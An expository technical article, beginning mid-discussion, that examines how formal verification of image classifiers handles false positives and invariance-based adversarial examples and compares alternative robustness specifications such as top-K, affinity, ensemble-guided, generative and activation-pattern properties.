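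There is some reason to expect this pattern, because attacks tend to reach labels that the network already scored highly. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, attacked 19,025 photographs and kept the altered images that also fooled a second network. About 71% of these received a label that was already among the second network's top five for the original photograph. When the photograph showed a dog, about 85% of the new labels were for other kinds of dog.

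A similar label is not always acceptable, since an expert on dogs would reject the wrong breed. The attacks also used a large budget, up to 38/255 in the ℓ∞ case, and nobody checked what other labels the same balls contained. Still, if a search usually reaches the most similar class first, the image it returns may be one of the easiest in the ball for an expert to excuse.

### How many verdicts changed

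Afzal and colleagues ran αβ-CROWN again on the three MNIST networks, this time with the guided property. For the two-layer network at ε = 0.03, they judged the new counterexamples by hand and found 22 false positives among 682, or 3.2%. The rate for the original property was about 11%. They present this as a large improvement, and as far as the counterexamples go, it is. The verdicts hardly changed:

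| Network | ε | Verified, original property | Verified, guided property | Violated, original property | Violated, guided property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.03 | 294 of 993 | 307 of 993 | 695 | 682 |
| 2 layers | 0.05 | 96 of 993 | 103 of 993 | 881 | 874 |
| 4 layers | 0.03 | 518 of 926 | 551 of 952 | 340 | 336 |
| 4 layers | 0.05 | 160 of 926 | 174 of 958 | 584 | 604 |
| 6 layers | 0.03 | 402 of 840 | 431 of 886 | 313 | 334 |
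| 6 layers | 0.05 | 102 of 840 | 116 of 890 | 507 | 544 |

On the two-layer network, the number of verified seeds rose by 13 at ε = 0.03 and by 7 at ε = 0.05. The number of timeouts stayed the same, so the number of "violated" verdicts fell by the same amounts. About 98% of the original "violated" verdicts remained at ε = 0.03, and 99% at ε = 0.05.

These are net changes, because the paper gives only totals, not the result for each seed. A seed can move from verified to violated if the ensemble rejects the network's label for it, since the unaltered seed then violates the guided property. If a few seeds did, the guided property cleared more than 13 others.

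The rows for the other two networks are harder to use because the number of seeds with a result differs between the two runs and, in the second run, between the two budgets. Afzal and colleagues do not explain these differences. Some of the rise from 518 to 551 verified seeds may come from the 26 additional seeds. In every row, verified seeds rose by less than two percentage points as a share of all seeds with a result.

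The effect is small partly because most digits are clear, as Tramèr and colleagues' test with people suggested. If the ensemble accepts only the label that the network gives the seed, the guided search is identical to the original and the verdict can't change. The paper doesn't report how many seeds had a second accepted label.

The other reason is that many balls with a false positive seem to contain a real bug too. In the original run, the hand check found 79 false positives and 616 true positives. In the guided run it found 22 and 660. If no other seeds changed category, the 79 seeds divide as follows:

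- At 13, the verifier proved the guided property.
- At 22, it returned another false positive.
- At 44, it returned a true positive.

On this reading, an expert who dismissed the original image and cleared the network would have missed a real bug at more than half of the 79 seeds.

That is probably an overestimate. The ensemble flagged only 35 of the 79 original false positives and rejected the new label on the rest. An ensemble that rejects the label 9 for an image altered towards a 9 will seldom accept 9 for the seed. So around most of the seeds it missed, the guided property should still have forbidden the new label, and the verifier should have returned much the same false positive again. That would leave about 40 false positives, but the second manual check found only 22. The verifier may have happened to return different images. Or the second check may have been stricter or less complete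 than the first, in which case some of the 44 "bugs" would have counted as false positives in the first check.

The count of verdicts is the better evidence here because it doesn't depend on how anyone judged the images. Afzal and colleagues argue that local robustness is too conservative for verifiers to declare a network trustworthy, even when experts would trust it. On the two-layer network, the re-run supports this for a net 13 of 993 seeds at ε = 0.03. In his thesis, Afzal advises developers to limit their reliance on local-robustness analysis because false positives are common. But a developer who relied on the "violated" verdicts for this network would have been misled at few seeds, even if some of the accompanying counterexample images were poor evidence.

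A more robust network might give a different result. This one fails on around 70% of its seeds at ε = 0.03, so a search that rules out one label can easily find a counterexample with another. In a network with few real bugs, a false positive is more likely to be the only kind of counterexample in its ball. Nobody seems to have tested the guided property on such a network.

### Labels chosen for the seed and applied to the whole ball

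Because the guided property applies the seed's accepted labels to the whole ball, it can report labels an expert would accept and miss labels an expert would reject. Suppose, as an invented example, that an image shows a closed loop with a faint tail at the top. It would be a 0 without the tail and a 6 with a bright one. An expert accepts only 0 when the tail's brightness is below 0.27, either label from 0.27 to 0.40, and only 6 above 0.40. The perturbation budget is 0.05, and the ensemble agrees with the expert about each seed.

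The seed's tail has brightness 0.30, so the accepted labels are 0 and 6. The ball includes an image whose tail has faded to 0.25, and that image is clearly a 0. If the network classifies it as a 6, that is a real mistake, but the guided search ignores it because the property accepts 6.

The property can forbid a reasonable label. The seed's tail has brightness 0.24, so the property accepts only the label 0. But the ball includes an image whose tail has brightness 0.28, which could be either a 0 or a 6. If the network classifies that image as a 6, the guided search can report it as a counterexample, even though the expert would accept the label.

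In the second case, someone can see the mistake because the verifier returns the image. Some of the 22 remaining false positives may have arisen this way. In the first case, the verifier may report that the property is verified and return no image. Around a seed that moved from violated to verified under the guided property, the network still changes its label somewhere, but only to another label on the seed's list. Someone may have looked at one such image and found the new label reasonable, but the property allows that label for every image in the ball, including any that clearly show the original digit.

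### Examining the rest of the ball

The developers of the verifier NNV say in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that it can construct the complete set of counterexamples for a network, but an expert could not look at every image in that set. In the competition, NNV first searches for a single counterexample. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property with approximate or exact methods, depending on the benchmark.

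Another option is to measure how much of the ball violates the property. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, count violations by calling an ordinary verifier repeatedly. They first check whether a region contains any violation, then whether it contains any input that is not a violation. If it contains both, they split the region in two and repeat. For a toy network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimal places, they found that 8,951 of the 10,201 possible input pairs violated the property. They also prove that exact counting is #P-complete, which is thought to make it even harder than finding one violation. Their exact method quickly becomes impractical as networks grow, so they also offer an approximate one.

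*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents a related tool, PREMAP2. It uses linear bounds and splitting to find parts of an input region where the network provably gives a chosen output, and estimates what share of the region those parts cover. For the seed that could be a 1 or a 7, one could run PREMAP2 once for each label and combine the results. Its image experiments are mainly on small patches, where only the pixels inside a square can change, rather than on balls, where every pixel can.

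A proportion would measure how likely random noise is to change the label, but it would not separate false positives from bugs, because neither method uses the expert's opinion of each image. Even a tiny proportion would give little reassurance if someone were searching for the bad images deliberately, for example with PGD.

An easier check is to run the verifier once for each wrong label and show the expert every image it finds. On MNIST there are at most nine images per seed, and for the digit that could be a 1 or a 7, the verifier should find the 8 as well as the 1. If the expert rejects the network's label for any of these images, the network has a bug near that seed. If the expert accepts every label, there may still be a bug, because the network could label one image a 1 with good reason and another in the same ball a 1 with none.

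## Can a verified result be wrong in the opposite way?

A ball that has been verified can still contain images that the network gets wrong. If the correct label changes somewhere in the ball, a network that gives every image the seed's label satisfies the property but is wrong there. The verifier returns no image with a "verified" verdict for an expert to check.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, called such images invariance-based adversarial examples, because the network's output is invariant when it should change. They set no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added one, because otherwise the definition is trivial: starting from any 8, one could pick any other digit that the network happens to misread as an 8. In their version, the seed x₀ is correctly classified, and an invariance adversarial example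 is an image x′ in the ball with

N(x′) = N(x₀), but O(x′) ≠ O(x₀),

where O gives a single label and x′ is not in the garbage class. If the expert may accept several labels, the equivalent condition is that the expert no longer accepts the seed's label for x′.

These images come from the same fault in the property as false positives. Suppose the seed is a 3 and the ball contains an image that is clearly a 5:

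| Network's label for the 5 | Is the network right? | Correct verdict for the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Violated, although this image is a false positive |
| 8 | No | Violated, and this image is a true positive |
| 3 | No | Verified, if the label is also 3 everywhere else in the ball |

If a verifier correctly reports "verified" here, the network must misread the 5.

A network that gives every image the same label is an extreme case. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that no perturbation can change its answer. Verified accuracy reveals this flaw, because the network misclassifies most of the test set. It would not reveal the flaw in their other example, a network that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or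 white, so rounding hardly affects accuracy. But if someone added strokes of brightness 0.49 to a 1 so that a person saw a 4, rounding would remove them all.

### Redrawing digits inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues tested how often MNIST digits have images like this nearby. For each test digit, their program took training images of other digits and tried small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It chose the version closest to the test digit, then moved each pixel of the test digit towards that version by at most ε. The program did not use a classifier, so the researchers could test many networks on the same images. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an editor that enforced the ε limit.

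Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of its viewers agreed on a label that differed from the original. The success rates were:

| ε | Automated images | Hand-made images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 21% may be too high. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, an earlier version of this study, has the same figure in a table. But according to its text, people agreed on a new label for only 14 of the 100 images, and on the original label for 74. Perhaps the 21% includes images where the most common answer was new but made up less than 70% of the answers. The 2020 paper has a similar problem in another experiment, where the counts of changed, unchanged and undecided images add up to 107, although there were only 100 images.

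The hand-made images are the better guide to what a ball contains, because a proof covers every image in the ball, including those a simple program fails to find. At ε = 0.4, at least 44 of the 50 digits had an image in their ball that people read as a different digit. A network that always agreed with people could therefore be locally robust at no more than six of the 50 digits.

### A proof of 87% and an agreement of 12%

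Some networks have much higher verified accuracy than that at ε = 0.4. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to train them. Each training step calculates a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, as a verifier would, and adjusts the network to raise it. This trains the network to keep the dataset label everywhere in the ball, whatever the images there look like.

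Tramèr and colleagues tested a network trained in this way, with a proved accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images generated automatically for that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time, and its label matched people's 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made images, its label matched people's 12% of the time.

People changed their label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a network that always gave the same label would score exactly 63% and 12%. The network's 12% therefore did not come from random outputs, although Tramèr and colleagues describe it as no better than chance.

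The proof is still correct. It establishes that, for at least 87% of the test digits, the network gives the dataset label to every image within 0.4 of the digit. The theorem doesn't cover people's labels for the altered images, so when the network calls a redrawn 3 a 3, it is doing what the proof guarantees. The 2019 training paper calls its verified error a guaranteed upper bound on test error under any perturbation within the budget. That is true if an error means any departure from the dataset label, but not if it means a wrong answer about the altered image. The bound for this network is 13%, but the network was wrong on 88% of the hand-made images.

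We can also estimate how many of the proofs cover a ball containing an image the network misreads. If the 50 hand-made digits are typical, about 88% of test digits have an image of another digit in their ball. The network is provably robust at 87% or more of test digits, so at least 75% of the test set must be in both groups. For each of these digits, the network misreads some image in the ball. The 75% is rough, since it comes from only 50 digits.

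Verifying more seeds could expose some of these mistakes. Suppose the network classifies an image of a 5 as a 3, and the image is an invariance adversarial example for a seed that is a 3. A verifier could report the same image as an ordinary counterexample if the test set also contains a 5 close enough to it. At ε = 0.4, the balls around a 3 and a 5 overlap only if the two seeds are at most 0.8 apart. Yang and colleagues found that the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image with a different label is 0.990, so most of these mistakes probably lie outside the balls of differently labelled seeds.

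Jacobsen and colleagues built an artificial problem in which the choice of seed determines which errors a search can find. Points lie on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to say which. It measures each point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the coordinates. One search starts from an inner point and increases those 10 coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, where the classifier still wrongly answers "inner". Another starts from an outer point, shrinks the other 490 coordinates and increases the 10 to compensate. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier's answer changes to "inner". However, a search that starts only from inner points, keeps every altered point on its original sphere and looks for a change of answer would find no errors.

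### The trade-off between sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr and colleagues call a network too sensitive if its label changes when the correct label does not, and too invariant if its label stays the same when the correct label changes. Training with a larger budget should reduce the first error but cause more of the second.

MNIST networks trained with PGD at budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 had accuracies of 0%, 6%, 92% and 93% under a PGD attack at ε = 0.3, measured against the original labels. As the training budget rose, the networks agreed with people less often on the successfully redrawn digits. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. Training at 0.2 therefore gave almost no protection against attacks at 0.3, but it made the network worse at following real changes of that size.

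They also compared existing networks. On the redrawn digits at ε = 0.4, an ordinary network matched people's new label 51% of the time, and one adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 did so 16% of the time. On the digits redrawn at ε = 0.3, the figures were 33% and 0%, but there were only about 21 images, so the 33% is seven images. In the 2019 version, the ordinary network also scored 0% on these digits. This second comparison is therefore weak evidence that robust training caused the difference.

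Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tested a different MNIST network on hand-made images from the 2020 study. The network agreed with people on 80.0% of them before adversarial training and 57.9% afterwards, while its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3 rose from 0% to 88.9%. This supports the trade-off, although 57.9% is not a possible score on the 100 images they say they used.

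A network can ignore such large changes and still classify ordinary digits well. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this is because tidy datasets contain clues that predict the label and are hard to alter, but do not determine what people see. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is fairly good evidence that a digit is an 8.

They give a mathematical example, simplified here. One feature, x₁, is either 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the correct label. Another feature, x₂, is either 1 or −1. In the dataset, x₂ has the same sign as x₁ about 95% of the time, but outside the dataset the two are almost unrelated. A classifier that uses only x₂ has 95% accuracy on the dataset, and a verifier could prove that no change smaller than 1 affects its answer. A change of 0.6 to x₁ is within that limit and reverses the correct label, but the classifier's output stays the same.

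If developers know that a feature is irrelevant, they can use data augmentation, varying the feature at random during training so that the network cannot rely on it. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits before each attack. The resulting networks were less able to keep the original label at large budgets, as they should be, and their labels matched people's more often. But the networks trained at large budgets still matched people's labels less often than an ordinary network did.

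Rauter and colleagues instead added 500 redrawn digits, labelled by ten people, to adversarial training. This raised agreement with people from 57.9% to 71.0% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 88.9% to 79.0%. The result depended on using both kinds of altered image together. When they added the redrawn digits only after adversarial training, accuracy under PGD fell to 52.1%.

### Smaller budgets and photographs

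These MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about six to thirteen times as large as the ones Afzal and colleagues used, which were ε = 0.03 and 0.05. At 0.05, an invariance adversarial example would need a seed that is already close to another digit, and such seeds are probably rare. Afzal and colleagues examined only the counterexamples, so their study does not show how many of the verified balls contained a mistake.

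The researchers also designed the altered images to change people's answers. The 88% is the share of seeds for which they succeeded, not the share of images in a ball that people would relabel. Random noise would almost never change which digit people see, so 88% shouldn't be treated as an error rate in ordinary use. But the proof still doesn't guarantee correct answers, because such a guarantee has to hold for every image in the ball.

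For photographs the evidence is less direct. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, divide CIFAR-10 perturbation budgets into three ranges. They treat changes of 8/255 as too small to alter the correct label. At 16/255, some attacked images look partly like another class, and at 32/255 many clearly do. For example, one frog looks partly like a deer at 16/255, but ordinary adversarial training still requires the network to label it a frog. They blame this conflict for a large loss of accuracy on unaltered images. With standard PGD training, that accuracy fell from 81.12% at a training budget of 8/255 to 64.93% at 16/255.

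Even 8/255 may not be entirely safe, since Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked images at that budget that most of their judges misread the same way the network did. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* includes the first verified results for CIFAR-10 at the larger budget of 16/255. Nobody seems to have repeated Tramèr and colleagues' experiment at that budget by asking people to label altered images from the verified balls.

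On larger photographs, Gaziv and colleagues changed most people's answers with an ℓ2 budget of 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs (about 130). If a verifier proved robustness at that budget, many of the balls would probably contain images that the network gets wrong, but test budgets are usually much smaller.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, studied much larger changes. They altered a photograph of a goose step by step towards one of a terrier, choosing changes that had little effect on the network's confidence. The final image looked almost exactly like the terrier, but the network still labelled it a goose with high confidence. The method worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

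They also measured average confidence in the original class across the region between a starting photograph and pairs of these final images. For the ResNet-50 architecture, it was 0.83 with adversarial training and 0.56 without, which fits the trade-off. For DeiT-S, it was lower with adversarial training (0.59) than without (0.68). The final images are far outside any ball that a verifier would check, so these measurements concern invariance in general rather than errors in verified results.

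## Can the property be rewritten to match expert judgment?

Local robustness fixes in advance which images the network has to label and which label it must give them. An expert would instead want the network's label to suit each altered image, so that N(x′) ∈ O(x′) for every x′ in the ball. A verifier can't check this directly because nobody can write O as a formula, so researchers have proposed substitutes that it can check. Some allow more labels, some change the set of images, and some ignore violations when the network is unsure.

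### Allowing more than one label

In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) argue that some counterexamples matter less than others. Mistaking a leopard for a jaguar is understandable, and if a photograph shows two subjects, the choice of label may be arbitrary. Top-k accuracy already allows for such cases by counting an answer as correct if the right label is among the k labels with the highest logits.

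The obvious equivalent is top-k robustness. The network is top-k robust at x₀ if Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x₀) for every x in the ball, where Fᵏ(x) is the set of k labels with the highest logits at x. With k = 1, this is local robustness.

With a larger k, a network can be locally robust and still fail. Suppose that small changes to the image can widen or narrow the gap between any two logits by up to 0.5:

| Seed | Highest logits | Can the top label change? | Can the top two labels change? |
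|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 7 | 7: 3.0, 1: 1.5, 9: 1.4 | No | Yes, 9 can replace 1 |
| A digit that could be a 0 or a 6 | 0: 3.0, 6: 2.8, 8: 2.0 | Yes, 6 can overtake 0 | No |

The clear 7 is not top-2 robust, because its second and third choices can trade places, which no expert would mind. Leino and Fredrikson's relaxed top-K robustness solves this by requiring top-k robustness for only one value of k between 1 and K. With K = 2, the clear 7 passes because its top label is stable, and the other digit passes because its top two are. Every locally robust network passes too, so this property really is a relaxation. (Their formula is slightly looser than their explanation, since it lets k differ from one altered image to the next. Their method proves the stricter version.)

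The method doesn't search the ball. It uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If L_ji is the Lipschitz constant of f_j − f_i, the gap between those two logits can change by at most εL_ji within the ball. For each k, the program computes

mᵏ(x₀) = min { f_j(x₀) − f_i(x₀) − εL_ji },

where j runs over the top k labels and i over all the others. If mᵏ(x₀) is positive, no outside label can overtake any of the top k. With ε = 0.1 and L = 5 for every pair, εL is the 0.5 in the example. For the digit that could be a 0 or a 6, m¹ = 3.0 − 2.8 − 0.5 = −0.3 and m² = 2.8 − 2.0 − 0.5 = 0.3, which proves top-2 robustness.

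This takes little more time than classifying the image. However, the program estimates the Lipschitz constants by multiplying together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input, and the result may be much too high. The network gives no answer when it can't certify any k, so an overestimate makes it reject images unnecessarily.

Under relaxed top-K robustness, the network's own output also determines which labels belong together. If its top two labels for a clear 1 are 1 and 3, it may switch between them and still pass. Affinity robustness adds expert judgment by requiring the top k labels to lie within a group chosen in advance. If the groups are {0, 6} and {1, 7}, the network may switch from 0 to 6 but not from 1 to 3.

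Leino and Fredrikson trained separate networks for each property and tested them at an ℓ2 budget of 0.141. EuroSAT contains satellite images of ten kinds of land. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five.

| Dataset | Property | Verified accuracy | Rejected images | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Local robustness | 74.9% | 20.4% | 86.2% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98.7% |
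| EuroSAT | Groups with highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% | 91.7% |
| EuroSAT | The same, plus a group for crops | 81.9% | 15.1% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Local robustness | 28.1% | 64.0% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Superclasses | 32.3% | 59.9% | 52.0% |

Each row uses its own property to score the network, so the rows don't measure the same thing. Under the looser properties, a seed counts as a success if the right label is anywhere in the certified set, even if the network's first choice is wrong. This is why the top-3 network's verified accuracy on EuroSAT can exceed the ordinary accuracy of the network trained for local robustness. These 2021 figures show how much a score depends on the property, but they are a poor guide to current networks. Some of the gain may still be real, because on CIFAR-100 the top-5 network gave an ordinary top-1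 guarantee for 5% of the images that the standard network had rejected.

EuroSAT is a good case for looser labels. Each image has one recorded label, but an image of a highway may also show a field or a river. The standard network rejected 39% of the test images labelled "highway". The top-3 network certified 72% of those rejected images, often with a sensible set of labels such as highway and annual crop.

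The chosen groups are less sensible. For every class c, the highway-and-river version allows the group {c, highway, river}. This excuses confusion between a highway and a river, but it also lets the network relabel a residential area as a river, whatever the image shows. Narrower groups have a similar problem. The group {4, 9} excuses the network for reading a 4 as a 9, whether the 4 is untidy or clear. The ensemble-guided property avoids this by choosing labels for each seed, though Afzal and colleagues call it incomparable with affinity robustness, because a network can satisfy either one without the other.

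*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, by Afzal and colleagues, describes extra layers that let ordinary verifiers check all three properties. In one of its examples, a network labels an MNIST 7 as a 9 after a change of 13/255. The network's top two labels are 7 and 9 for both images, so the change violates local robustness but not top-2 robustness.

### Fitting the region to the image

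The other approach is to keep the single label but check a different set of images, for example by giving each image its own ε. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen describe finding the largest robust ball by binary search in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*. For the two-pixel network from the first section, the search might find a counterexample at ε = 0.04 and prove robustness at 0.02, then keep halving the interval until it settles just below 0.025.

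The resulting ball contains no counterexamples, so it contains no false positives. But its size, like Bosman and colleagues' estimates, depends on the network and not on the expert, so the ball may still include images of another class.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's system, MaRVeL, gives each pixel a separate interval. In the two-pixel example, the seed is (0.50, 0.40) and the margin is x₁ − x₂ − 0.05, so raising x₁ or lowering x₂ is harmless. The largest robust ball around the seed is a square with sides of about 0.05. A box with separate intervals can extend from just above 0.475 to 1 in x₁ and from 0 to just below 0.425 in x₂, and its area is about 90 times as large.

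MaRVeL finds such boxes in real networks by alternating between an optimiser and a verifier. The optimiser proposes a box, and the verifier finds the points in it where the margin is smallest. The optimiser then uses the gradients at those points to work out which intervals it can widen. If the verifier finds a counterexample, MaRVeL returns to the last verified box and limits further growth in that direction. On average, its boxes were 5.1 times as wide as those from earlier methods, but they took about 20 times as long to compute.

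A bigger box can be a worse match for expert judgment. MaRVeL widens the intervals of pixels that have little effect on the network's answer, but some of those pixels may matter to people. If the answer doesn't depend on the bar at the top of a 7, the box can include images with no bar at all. It then contains a clear 1, and the proof guarantees that the network classifies it as a 7.

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) limits pixels to coordinated changes, such as those from a filter applied to the image, instead of letting each pixel vary independently. A region made by blurring the seed, for example, would leave out many of the faint pixel patterns that PGD finds. Whether such a region stays within one class depends on the transformation, since a 6 rotated slightly is still a 6 but becomes a 9 after half a turn.

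### Regions from generative models

A more ambitious approach uses a second network to define which images belong to a class. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, train a generative model for each digit. The model G_c turns a list of random numbers z, called noise, into an image of the digit c. A classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of randomly chosen z, it labels G_c(z′) as c for every z′ within ε of z.

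The ball is now defined in the generator's noise space instead of pixel space, so a small step can move or bend a whole stroke. The region can therefore include a shifted 1 that is far from the original in pixel distance, without including every unrelated image at that distance. Connecting the generator's output to the classifier's input makes one larger network, which a verifier can treat like any other.

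G_c is not guaranteed to draw a c every time. Fijalkow and Gupta asked five people to judge 100 generated digits. They correctly identified 96, while the other four were "rubbish" or looked like the wrong digit. Setting δ to 0.04 would allow for those four, but it would also let a classifier fail on a different 4% of images, all of them clear. Ambiguous images cause another problem, because if the models for 0 and 6 can both draw the same image, the property requires the classifier to give it both labels.

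Eight classifiers that scored above 99% on the MNIST test set scored between 92.8% and 97.7% on images from generators trained with rotated and shifted digits. Some of that drop may come from bad images produced by the generators. These scores also only test individual images. At the time, proving robustness around one noise vector took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, and a good estimate of robustness needed tens of thousands of proofs. At one minute each, 10,000 proofs would take about a week. Fijalkow and Gupta instead searched for pairs of nearby noise vectors whose images the classifier labelled differently. Today's verifiers are much faster, but bad images from the generator would still be a problem.

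### Regions from the network's own activity

Balls around training images cover very few new images. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that even the two closest MNIST images of the same digit are farther apart in ℓ∞ distance than 0.05, the largest budget in the 2021 competition. They looked for similarities inside the network instead.

A ReLU neuron is active if its output is above zero. For each digit, Geng and colleagues counted how often each neuron was active across the training images. At δ = 0.99, the digit's activation pattern lists the neurons that were active for at least 99% of its images and those that were inactive for at least 99%. The region consists of every input that matches both lists, however far it is from any training image.

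A lower δ adds more neurons to the lists, so fewer images match. Adding up their counts for the 10,000 test images gives:

| δ | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

For the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, the pattern matched 84% of the test images of 1s and no images of other digits. The verifier Marabou proved that the network labels every matching input as a 1. This proof covers a large share of unseen images, which ordinary balls cannot do. Marabou also helped prove that no input matches the patterns of two digits at δ = 0.99, although such inputs exist for every pair of digits at δ = 1.00.

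The patterns seem to exclude most ordinary images of other digits, but this doesn't show that they exclude altered images like Tramèr and colleagues' redrawn digits, which ordinary test sets don't include. If someone redraws a 1 as a 7 and the network still activates in the usual way for a 1, the image is inside the region, and the proof guarantees that the network will wrongly label it a 1.

A pattern can also exclude real bugs. A network that labels an altered but still clear 1 as an 8 can pass verification if the image produces activity that doesn't match the pattern. Geng and colleagues took seven seeds with known counterexamples and restricted each ball to images that match the seed's pattern. All seven passed at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.99, and six also passed at ε = 0.3. The known counterexamples were still in the original balls, but they no longer counted because they didn't match the patterns.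 Nobody checked whether an expert would have accepted the network's labels for them.

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) enlarge the regions by removing neurons from a pattern, keeping each removal only if Marabou can still prove the label. In one two-dimensional slice of the inputs to an aircraft collision-avoidance network, balls around three examples covered 4.23% of the area where the advice is "weak left". A pattern learned from the whole area covered 26.36%, and removing neurons raised this to 32.43%. On images, however, removing neurons could also let in more pictures of other classes, and the proof would show only that the network gives every picture in the region the same label.

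### Ignoring violations with low confidence

A network's confidence in a label is the probability it calculates from the logits. For label t, this is

Conf_t(x) = exp(f_t(x)) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x)).

*Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* also defines relaxed robustness, which uses a confidence threshold τ. For every image in the ball, the network must either keep the seed's label or give the new label a confidence below τ. In one example, the network labels a photograph a horse with 85.64% confidence. After a change of up to 16/255, it labels the image a deer with 24.13% confidence. Every counterexample in this ball has a confidence below 80%, so the network passes when τ is 80%.

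A confidence threshold removes a false positive only if the network has low confidence on the same images that the expert finds ambiguous. If an altered photograph still clearly shows a horse and the network labels it "deer" with low confidence, the threshold hides a real mistake. If a 0 has turned into a clear 6 and the network labels it "6" with high confidence, the verifier still reports a violation that an expert would dismiss.

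The threshold is also approximate. Exponentials are difficult for verifiers, so Afzal and colleagues replace confidence with the top logit's lead over the runner-up. For an 80% threshold, the required lead is ln 4, or about 1.39. Any smaller lead guarantees a confidence below 80%, but the confidence can still be below 80% when the lead is larger. With ten classes and nine tied rivals, for example, a lead of 1.39 means a confidence of only 31%. The verifier could therefore report a violation that should not count, though anyone could catch it by calculating the confidence for the returned image.

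More seriously, a network with low confidence everywhere passes automatically. Suppose a ten-class network gives one label a logit of 10 and the rest 0, for a confidence of about 99.96%. Dividing every logit by 100 leaves the labels unchanged but lowers the confidence to 10.9%. If the network had this pattern of logits on every image, the rescaled version would pass at any threshold above 11% while making the same mistakes as before. Such a result means little without the share of ordinary test images on which the network's confidence exceeds the threshold.

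The same researchers also define a stricter property, strong robustness. If the network is confident about the seed, it must stay reasonably confident in the same label throughout the ball. The network fails on a photograph of a ship because its confidence drops from 96.17% to 22.21%, even though the label stays the same. Such a drop could reveal a weakness that local robustness misses. But if the change has made the image ambiguous, lower confidence is the right response, and the violation is another false alarm.

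Confidence is more useful for global robustness, which applies to every pair of nearby inputs instead of one seed at a time. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that local robustness can't express global robustness, because global robustness compares two runs of the network. Izza and Marques-Silva showed that, without some exception, no network that uses two or more labels could satisfy global robustness.

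*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires two nearby inputs to have the same label only if the network's confidence in at least one of them exceeds a threshold. A network can satisfy this by being unsure near its decision boundaries, as a sensible person would be. Athavale and colleagues check the property by joining two copies of the network and running the verifier Marabou on the combined network.

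They tested small networks on tables of personal data, so their results are weak evidence about networks that classify images. For a network that predicts credit risk, Marabou found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75. It proved the property for three other networks at thresholds above 0.5. At least two of those three choose between only two classes, so their confidence is never below 0.5 and the proofs cover almost every input. Such a network can hardly be using the numerical inputs to choose a label. Passing a global test may therefore mean that the network ignores information it should use.

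### The image that could be a 0 or a 6

Afzal and colleagues' MNIST digit illustrates the differences. The network changes its label from 0 to 6, and the expert would accept either label for both the seed and the altered image. Suppose also that 0 and 6 are the network's top two labels throughout the ball, and that its confidence in the 6 is 45%.

| Property | Result for this seed | What people must supply | A real failure it could hide |
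|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Violated | ε | A clear 6 that the network still calls a 0 |
| Relaxed top-2 | Verified | ε and K | A clear 0 that the network calls a 6 |
| Affinity with the group {0, 6} | Verified | ε and the groups | The same, around every seed |
| Ensemble-guided | Verified if the ensemble accepts both labels | ε and a trusted ensemble | A clear 0 in this ball that the network calls a 6 |
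| Largest robust ball | A radius too small to reach the 6 | Nothing more | Any mistake beyond that radius |
| Separate pixel intervals | A box that leaves out the 6 | A measure of the box's size | A new stroke that the network ignores |
| Generative model for 0 | A failure, if the model can draw the 6 nearby | Labelled training images, ε, δ and a check of generated images | Mistakes on images the model never draws |
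| Activation pattern for 0 | Verified, if the network labels all matching inputs as 0 | Labelled training images and δ | A mistake that causes unusual activity |
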